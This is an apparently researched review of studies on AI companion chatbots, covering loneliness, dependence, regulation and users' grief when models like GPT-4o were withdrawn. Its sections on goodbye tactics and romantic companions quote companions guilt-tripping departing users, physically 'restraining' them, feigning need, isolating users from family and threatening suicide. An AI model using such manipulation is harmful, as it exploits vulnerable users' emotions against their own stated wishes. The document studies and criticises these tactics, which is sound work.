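Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, of 1,131 Character.AI users, more than 200 of whom also donated their chats. Just under 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the app. But slightly more than half described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated chats involved emotional or social support. People may come for entertainment and form something closer to a friendship, or they may be embarrassed to say they came for company.

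People who used the app for companionship had lower well-being than those who used it for other things, however the researchers measured companionship. The link was stronger among people who said companionship was their main reason for using the app and were willing to share a lot about themselves. In human relationships, by contrast, opening up to someone usually goes with better well-being.

The link between disclosure and lower well-being may exist because people in a crisis have more to disclose. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state would have had low well-being whether or not they told a chatbot about it. This is a simpler explanation than the alternative, which is that a chatbot can't confide in return, so the user never gets the closeness that normally follows. The link was also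 not significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbot.

Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but this did not seem to make up for the lack of friends. The link between seeking companionship from chatbots and low well-being was about the same however many close ties people had.

In Zhang and colleagues' paper, people who used chatbots more intensely had higher well-being on the whole. People with more close friends also had higher well-being, but this link was weaker among heavy users. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots might weaken the benefits of friendship. The same figures can also be read as showing that the link between heavy use and higher well-being was strongest among people with few friends, which would fit the idea that chatbots help isolated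 people. The figures don't really support the further claim in Stanford HAI's article that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks.

Neither interpretation is reliable, because the study collected data from each person only once. The questions also overlap. Three of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends were almost bound to score lower. The intensity scale included how emotionally connected people felt to their chatbots, so it measured more than hours of use.

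The study does show that people who seek companionship from chatbots disproportionately have few others to confide in, at least among American users of one app. This resembles Galanter's finding, but it does not yet show whether chatbots make it harder for these people to find friends.

### A stranger, a chatbot and a journal

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared texting a chatbot with two alternatives. They randomly assigned 296 students in their first semester at university to spend two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student or writing one sentence a day in a journal.

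Sam was meant to be an ideal supportive friend. According to PsyPost, its instructions were to listen actively, validate emotions and show care without judging. Students in both texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day on average.

404 Media reports that over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a peer. It fell by about 2% both among those who used a chatbot that steadily validated them and among those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal.

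Students who texted either Sam or a peer did, however, end up with less negative mood than those who kept a journal, according to Metko's summary of the study. It seems that mood can improve without loneliness decreasing.

The peers had one large advantage over Sam because they met their partners in person at the start. They also attended the same university, at a time when almost everyone there was looking for friends, and might run into each other in the cafeteria. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a possible friend, and a stranger in another city might have helped much less. But this is also a realistic difference between people and chatbots, since students could never have met Sam in person.

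With about 100 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit of the chatbot over the journal. It provides no evidence that Sam made anyone lonelier.

The students could keep texting for a week after the trial. The share who kept texting their human partner was more than twice the share who kept texting Sam. If Sam's validation had made many students dependent, more of them should have kept texting it. But two weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, and students who wanted a chatbot could have used ChatGPT instead.

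### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from much shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, measured how lonely people felt just before and just after using a companion chatbot. A single session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The researchers then followed people for seven days and found that the chatbot kept reducing loneliness throughout.

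They also tested why this happens by comparing three chatbots: a full companion, an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler program that could do only basic tasks. The chatbot's performance mattered, but whether users felt heard seemed to matter more. This fits Reis's idea of perceived partner responsiveness.

De Freitas's experiments and Li's trial don't necessarily conflict. Asking people how lonely they feel minutes after a friendly conversation can detect relief that may be gone by the next morning. Li and colleagues compared students' loneliness before and after the two weeks, which would mostly miss such relief. People in an experiment on a chatbot meant to comfort them may also feel some pressure to say that it worked. PsyPost covers another study in which college students reported feeling less lonely after using Replika. It has a similar weakness because it relied on self-reports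 from students who may have expected the app to help.

Chatbots designed to improve mental health have done better over longer periods. One trial randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to an AI app called Flourish or to a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app had more positive moods and were more resilient. They also felt closer to their community and less lonely.

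This trial was longer and larger than Li's, and it found a benefit to loneliness that Li's did not. That may partly be because Sam was meant to be a friend, whereas Flourish delivered short exercises meant to stop distress from building up. The comparison groups also differed. Students on a waiting list get nothing and know it, which can make any app look effective, while Li's journal writers had a small daily task that might have helped them a little.

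A chatbot can also help people deal with each other. In another experiment from Dunn's laboratory, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest used an AI for something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This is close to the opposite of capture, because preparing with the AI led people back to someone they had been avoiding.

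Other studies suggest that the same chatbot can help users in one way and harm them in another. Petrova's *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (2026) reports research in which companions improved users' mental health but may have harmed their offline relationships. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study that used social media posts to investigate companions' effects outside the laboratory and found both comfort and signs of growing distress. However, the researchers did not decide who used a companion, and people whose lives are getting worse may be the most likely to start using one.

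### Minutes, weeks and months

Together, the studies seem to show that chatbots ease loneliness for minutes or days, make little difference over several weeks and make it slightly worse over months, though this pattern may be too neat. Dunn suggests something similar when she compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine if you're starving but no substitute for proper food.

Results across these time scales are hard to compare because the methods change too. Almost all of the evidence on minutes and weeks comes from experiments in which researchers decided who would use which chatbot. The evidence on months comes from surveys of people who decided for themselves. If lonely people turn to chatbots, as both of Folk and Dunn's measures suggest, surveys will tend to make chatbots look harmful even if they have no effect on loneliness. The surveys could therefore show worse results than the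 experiments even if chatbots have much the same effect after a year as after a month.

There is fairly good evidence that lonely people use chatbots more, but only weak evidence that chatbots make people lonely. The trials also make a large effect on the average person unlikely, at least within a month and at a few minutes a day. They provide little evidence about someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours a night for many months. Nobody has randomly assigned people to use one that much, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

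The short-term relief could still contribute to dependence, even if it never makes anyone lonelier. As in Galanter's relief effect, someone who feels better for an evening after using a chatbot, but is no less lonely the next day, has a reason to open the app again. The students in Li's trial mostly didn't return to the app, but they were surrounded by people their own age who also wanted company.

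How much a person loses by talking to a chatbot probably depends on what they would have done otherwise. A housebound widower who talks to one instead of watching television may lose nothing and enjoy his evenings more. A new student who talks to one instead of texting someone down the corridor could miss out on a friendship and have no way of knowing it.

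## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Makers of companion apps often have a reason to delay a user's departure, because many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts or purchases, and people who stay longer tend to bring in more revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how the apps reply when a user says goodbye.

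In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations overall, but in more than half of the longest ones. An app can recognize from a goodbye that a user is about to leave.

### Six answers to a goodbye

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four casual messages with a companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps, with a new account or conversation each time, and sorted the replies by hand. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although GPT-4o sent them rather than human users.

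On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. Flourish, the sixth app and the well-being app that left students less lonely in the six-week trial, used none of the tactics in 200 goodbyes.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and his co-authors asked 1,161 people to talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was chosen at random from a polite farewell and five of the tactics. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

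| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
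| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3% | Not tested |
| Polite farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

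Even excluding replies like "You're leaving already?", the five apps responded to about a quarter of goodbyes with one of the other tactics. Calling such replies manipulative may seem harsh, since friends often say the same thing to each other.

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages sent, and it is so large partly because people who got the polite farewell sent hardly any (0.2 on average, compared with 3.6 for the most effective tactic). Measured by time, the most effective tactic added 82 seconds.

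A pop-up also told the participants when their time was up and asked them to choose a farewell, so they had not decided to leave on their own. People with their own reason to leave would probably be harder to delay. On the other hand, the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and a plea from a companion of two years might affect people more.

### Why people stayed

The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of these, people repeated that they were leaving. Many (43%) were polite. After a message in which Jessie grabbed their arm, one person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others pushed back, and one wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". When Jessie claimed to have one more thing to say, everyone wanted to know what it was.

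Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained why people stayed. Angrier participants sent more messages but did not stay longer, presumably because they sent a quick retort and left.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the promise of one more thing. This promise made people more curious than a polite farewell (about 68 points out of 100 versus 51), but it did not make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more. It worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it does not seem to need much of a bond.

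However, the researchers themselves estimated that curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of the extra time in this experiment. Perhaps most people waited to hear the rest, as they would with any acquaintance who had something to add.

Staying longer without expecting to enjoy it resembles the gap between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues looked for in their trial. But staying for a minute and a half out of curiosity or politeness is very different from craving. These experiments show that an app can briefly override a person's stated wish to stop, which matters more for capture than for dependence. They don't show that the tactics make anyone dependent.

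### What the tactics cost the company

In another experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye to a made-up companion app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, 70 when it said it needed the user and 60 when it demanded an answer. People were also more inclined to warn others about the app in the last three cases.

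"You're leaving already?" and the promise of one more thing did not significantly raise people's intention to quit, although people rated both as more manipulative than the neutral reply. One of these tactics had kept people longest in the first experiment, so a company that dropped only the tactics its users complained about would keep the most effective one.

The experiment's neutral reply, a curt "Okay. That's all for now", may also have put people off, so all the tactics might have seemed more off-putting when compared with a warmer goodbye. Participants also judged an app they had never used from a single exchange, and people who say they would quit an app often don't.

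### Sixteen romantic relationships

Users in an established relationship could have more trouble leaving than people who met Jessie that day. De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun such a relationship between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats.

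Several companions claimed to need care. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and did not accept her assurances that she did. When a man using ChatGPT told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Six of the 16 people had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant, so this behaviour is not limited to products sold as partners.

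Companions also presented the relationship as unique and irreplaceable, and some suggested that other people would not understand the user. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not see how precious the concert was to her and promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood. Another woman's companion acted jealous of her boyfriend. While she was visiting him, it sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else and telling her "I could be better".

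Chen and Hiniker report that companions made their love conditional on what the user put into the relationship. In the clearest example, a companion angrily blocked a woman whenever they argued, and she had to win it back. These quarrels quickly used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more.

One Character.AI companion called its user an idiot and told her what to wear. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She left anyway, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

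One Replika user, however, told her companion that she would like to go out and talk to people instead, and it agreed that this might be good for her, adding that she would always have it as well. She later had second thoughts about deleting the app after a farewell conversation, but by the time of the study, her relationship and five of the others had ended. By contrast, a man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid kept going back because the characters seemed so lifelike. He comes closest to dependence as this report defines it, although he also thought the app helped his mental health.

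A study like this can show that a behaviour exists, because the screenshots record what the companions wrote and similar behaviour appeared on several platforms. It can also show how the messages felt to the people who received them, which the experiments with Jessie could hardly do.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some because they had posted about their relationships. People with a dramatic story are more likely to post, and the interview asked about conflicts, so the one companion that threatened suicide among 16 participants cannot be used to estimate how often companions do this. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the companions weakened anyone's relationships with other people.

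### Where the behaviour comes from

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". But they studied what the companions wrote, and the same words could have at least three causes.

A company might intend its app to discourage users from leaving. Its staff could instruct the model to show sadness at a goodbye or to end every reply with a question. The company might instead train the model on how long people talk or how often they return. Pleading might then become more common because it keeps users talking or brings them back, even if no one asked for it, much as training on ratings can produce flattery. Role-play is a third possible cause. If a user asks the model to play a jealous boyfriend, it will probably object when she goes out.

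A model might even produce pleas to stay without any of these, because its training data includes a great deal of fiction in which lovers rarely part with a simple goodbye.

Role-play is the easiest source to test from outside. Researchers could say the same goodbye to two characters on the same app, one possessive and one with no particular personality. If only the possessive character pleads with the user to stay, its description is probably the cause.

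To detect an effect of training, researchers would need to compare versions of the model from before and after the company trained it for engagement, giving both the same instructions. The best evidence of deliberate design would be the instructions themselves and the company's records of why staff wrote them. Repeating the test without the instructions would show how much they matter. The woman whose quarrels led to a paywall may have encountered a sales tactic, but any lively conversation uses up free messages. Company logs showing that companions started more arguments with people on the free plan would be much stronger evidence of a sales tactic.

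De Freitas and his co-authors used a new Replika profile for each conversation and chatted about ordinary things, so role-play by the user cannot explain why 31% of Replika's goodbyes were manipulative. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they talked to randomly selected popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy. The high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie might therefore partly reflect which characters are popular there.

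Another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a character with a mental illness, from a book the woman had not read. She had not asked for this behavior, and the company may not have planned it, but the company could still have prevented the threat. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, but not which of its features are responsible.

Regulators can demand evidence on design and training, most of which outsiders cannot see. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

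### What the law now requires

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), is already in force. It deals mainly with suicide, sexual content involving minors and whether users know they are talking to a machine. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more. The final law left this requirement out.

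Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) goes further for minors and even covers "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Oregon. China's rules have applied since 15 July 2026 and also protect adults, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

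| | Dependence | Reminders | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California (SB 243)** | No rule | A break reminder every three hours for known minors | No rule |
| **Washington (HB 2225)** | For minors, no outputs designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | A reminder that it is an AI every three hours, or every hour for minors | For minors, no simulated distress, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to go |
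| **China** | No excessive catering to users that makes them dependent and damages their real relationships | A reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent warning at signs of over-dependence | An easy exit, and no continuing the conversation to obstruct it |

California added to its rules on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. American adults still have no comparable protection against products that encourage dependence.

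Reminders every two or three hours are too infrequent to counter most of the effects found in the experiments, because the goodbye tactics work within a minute or two. Washington's ban on simulated distress would cover "I need you!" but may not cover "one more thing", which kept people much longer. China's rule on leaving addresses both tactics better because it concerns whether the app stops when the user asks, regardless of what the app says to delay them.

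Some of these rules also depend on whether the company designed the behaviour. Washington's bans on excessive praise and isolation apply to outputs "designed" to have those effects, so a company might argue that its model learned the behaviour in training. The state's ban on simulated distress does not include the word "designed". China forbids companies to make dependence a goal of the service, which could be hard to prove, but its rule on users leaving requires no proof of intent.

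Chinese regulators can fine a company up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines would hardly affect a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service. China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down user-built personas with about ten days' notice, which left some people grieving. Just Security points out that the rules don't clearly define the "sustained emotional interaction" they cover, and that many smaller apps carried on.

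ByteDance directed users of its Doubao app to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which specialises in chatting with characters. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who had to keep swearing that she loved her companion was also using Maoxiang, though it is unclear whether this was before or after the rules took effect.

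## When a companion changes or is withdrawn

Companies sometimes change or remove a companion that many thousands of people talk to. This is close to a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing for many people at once. Researchers could not ethically take a companion away from a random half of its long-standing users, but users' reactions when a company removes one give some idea of how strong the bond was.

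### Replika in February 2023

Until early 2023, paying users of Replika could flirt and have sexual conversations with their companions, a feature known as erotic role-play. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka responded by removing the feature worldwide without telling users first.

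*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that used to return a user's advances began replying "let's change the subject". Some users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the old version. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Italy fined the company 5 million euros in 2025, and the app remains banned there.

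De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The total number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 before the change to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health problems after the change.

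The forums did not turn negative in the same way in February 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and a general dislike of updates are unlikely explanations. But the software that sorted the posts by emotion made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had classed as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing a Replika altogether. People also posted four times as often after the change, and those with a complaint probably had more reason to post, so the figures can't show what share of users was upset.

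### OpenAI removes GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to it in April 2025. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it and existing conversations opened in GPT-5.

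*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users lamenting the loss of models that had doubled as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

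*OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (Daring Fireball, 2025) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. VentureBeat reports that he also saw a risk for a "small percentage" of those who used ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, because it could reinforce delusions or undermine their long-term well-being.

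On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models let people choose a friendlier tone and that only 0.1% of users still picked GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

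The 0.1% figure shows that most people moved on, but the remaining group was larger than it sounds. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying users, so anyone on the free plan who missed it could not have chosen it.

Software developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer, and some devoted users kept talking to it through that access. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) found the campaign to save the model still running in October 2026, when one supporter asked OpenAI to publish the trained model so that it would survive without the company. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date developers lose access too.

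### Which changes people mourn

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things, including Replika, had ceased to exist, and to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn each one. Replika averaged 64, above a favourite game character (55) or brand (47) but below a pet (75). Users expected to be as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn the app less. Mourning therefore seems to be more than disappointment at losing a good product.

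In another survey, 101 Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. They felt no closer to their colleagues than to the brands they bought, so they may have been unusually solitary.

Two experiments, with 320 and 302 participants, then tested what kind of change hurts. Users of various companion apps each imagined a randomly assigned update to their own companion.

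| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| First | The companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| First | The companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| Second | No change | 14 |
| Second | The companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | The companion can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds of them at once | 40 |

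The last result is the most surprising, because participants mourned even though they agreed that this update made the companion more capable. Presumably they mourned because the update made them less special.

The researchers also measured whether people felt the original companion was gone and how far they devalued the new version. The feeling that it was gone helped explain both the mourning and the devaluing. This is a little circular, since thinking the original is gone is almost the same as thinking you have lost it. The experiments are better evidence that the option to go back helps, although even with that option, a cold companion caused much more mourning than an unchanged one. Participants were also predicting how they would react to an update, and they may be wrong.

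The results fit the reception of GPT-5, which OpenAI presented as an advance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, disputes the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors have less empathy. But users who miss GPT-4o may not be consoled by a successor that is equally empathetic.

### What GPT-4o's users wrote

De Freitas and his team later compared the two events using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The rise was probably smaller for ChatGPT because many people on its forums use it for work rather than companionship.

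About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these terms are language markers, not clinical assessments. Some of the posts may not describe harm from the update, since a person might write that they had been depressed until GPT-4o helped them.

Two studies looked at posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. One of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, which two researchers read and coded. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

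Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model coded the posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% cited its style and the quality of its replies, and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement. So far only one human coder has checked how the reasons were coded, on a sample of 200 posts, and agreed moderately well with the model's coding.

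Relationships were the most common reason in Wu's study, but most posts that gave reasons didn't mention them. They appeared in about 15% of all posts clear enough to code, compared with Lai's 27%. Much of the difference may be because Wu counted attachment only when somebody used it as an argument for keeping the model.

Neither study shows how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged ten posts each. That is about one account for every 110,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Lai adds that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

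### The users' case

Many of these users would deny that their distress shows anything wrong with them. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user called the change a "bait-and-switch" and wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

They also argue that OpenAI broke their trust. It removed a model they were paying for without warning. After restoring it, OpenAI sometimes switched emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Altman promised "plenty of notice", but OpenAI gave users 15 days. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, which must have seemed callous to anyone grieving. In 46% of the posts that made a demand in Wu's study, users wanted the company to explain itself or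 take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% in which they wanted access to the model. In another 13%, they objected to insulting portrayals of users, for example as addicted or delusional.

Claims that GPT-4o helped people are hard to assess, because users know whether they felt better but not how they would have felt without it. Others say it did serious harm. The Decoder reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That doesn't show the model was more dangerous than others, because it was ChatGPT's default for over a year and would appear in many cases anyway.

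The complaint about trust is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether the relationships were good for people. OpenAI abruptly ended something valuable if they were, and removing the model overnight was risky for people if they had become dependent. OpenAI may still have been right to retire GPT-4o, since a company can't run every old model forever and had reason to worry about this one. But it could have given people months to prepare. No platform has deliberately designed how such relationships should end, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026).

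### Grief is not dependence

People grieve for good relationships as well as bad ones. If a woman cries for a week when her dog dies, her grief shows that she was attached to it, not that having a dog harmed her. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can even make people more resilient. In his view, the danger is that it leaves them vulnerable to whatever the company does.

Concluding that someone was dependent requires further signs. They might be unable to work, sleep or calm down long after the loss, or have no one else to turn to. They might also have kept using the companion although it was clearly harming them. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021 that found something closer to dependence. Some users felt that Replika had needs and emotions of its own which they had to look after. A person who feels responsible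 for a companion has a reason to stay even if the relationship makes them unhappy.

The two can be hard to tell apart in individual cases. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and lost her AI partner when Chinese platforms removed user-built companions in July 2026. A month later, she was so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. Before, she would have sent him a photo of the cut and waited for his sympathy. At night she reads their old conversations until she falls asleep.

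She is plainly grieving, but her life has outwardly gone on as before, and she chose not to recreate him elsewhere, though other users tried to recreate their companions. She has told nobody about the relationship. She may be embarrassed, or she may have no one to tell, which would suggest dependence. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes another woman, Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Her reaction also shows a strong attachment, but people cry for days after ordinary breakups too.

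The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Fortune (2026) that healthy people may be fine after losing a favourite chatbot, while others may grieve as if for a close friend because they have lost support they relied on. To find out how many people respond each way, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after a loss and ask about their sleep, work, friends and sadness. Galanter did part of this with former members of the Unification Church, most of whom had adjusted within a few years.

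The studies of Replika and GPT-4o counted posts instead, and both natural experiments ended early. Luka restored the old Replika after seven weeks and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, so nobody could see whether users would have recovered without them. GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026 was a better test. Posts peaked around that date and then gradually declined, which could mean that people recovered, gave up hope or found the model through a developer's account. Someone like Cheng Yu, who kept her loss to herself, would not appear in the counts.

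## What conversation logs show about dependence and lost judgement

Conversation logs can include people like Cheng Yu, because they record what users write to the AI. Researchers have studied two collections. One is a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which gives an idea of how common signs of dependence and poor judgement are. The other shows what happens in severe cases, through the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, came to harm.

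### Disempowerment potential

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. This gave them access to data outsiders cannot see, but they were also assessing their employer's product.

The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened, so they measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment.

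Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend's late replies mean he is cheating. If Claude says he definitely is, that is potential reality distortion, because Claude can't know. If she asks whether it would be wrong to forgive him and simply adopts Claude's verdict, that is potential value judgement distortion. If she has Claude write a break-up message and sends it unchanged, that is potential action distortion.

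Sharma and colleagues also looked for four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. For example, patients treat doctors as authorities and usually benefit from it. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| | What a severe case involves | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Forms of potential** | | |
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
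| Value judgement distortion | The user consistently leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| **Amplifying factors** | | |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of who they are depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
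| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reliance is closest to emotional dependence, though it also covers practical matters, as when some users asked Claude questions like "should I shower or eat first". The three forms of potential relate to a person's judgement, which is one of the things capture weakens.

As in Phang and colleagues' study, a model read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded the 93% that seemed irrelevant, such as requests for help with code. A more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised groups of similar conversations.

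### How common the signs are

Each severe form of disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Milder signs were more common. For example, moderate attachment and moderate reliance each appeared in roughly 1 in 450 to 500 conversations.

These averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the researchers found hardly any disempowerment potential. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% showed moderate or severe potential. The overall rates could be much higher for a chatbot that people mainly use for company.

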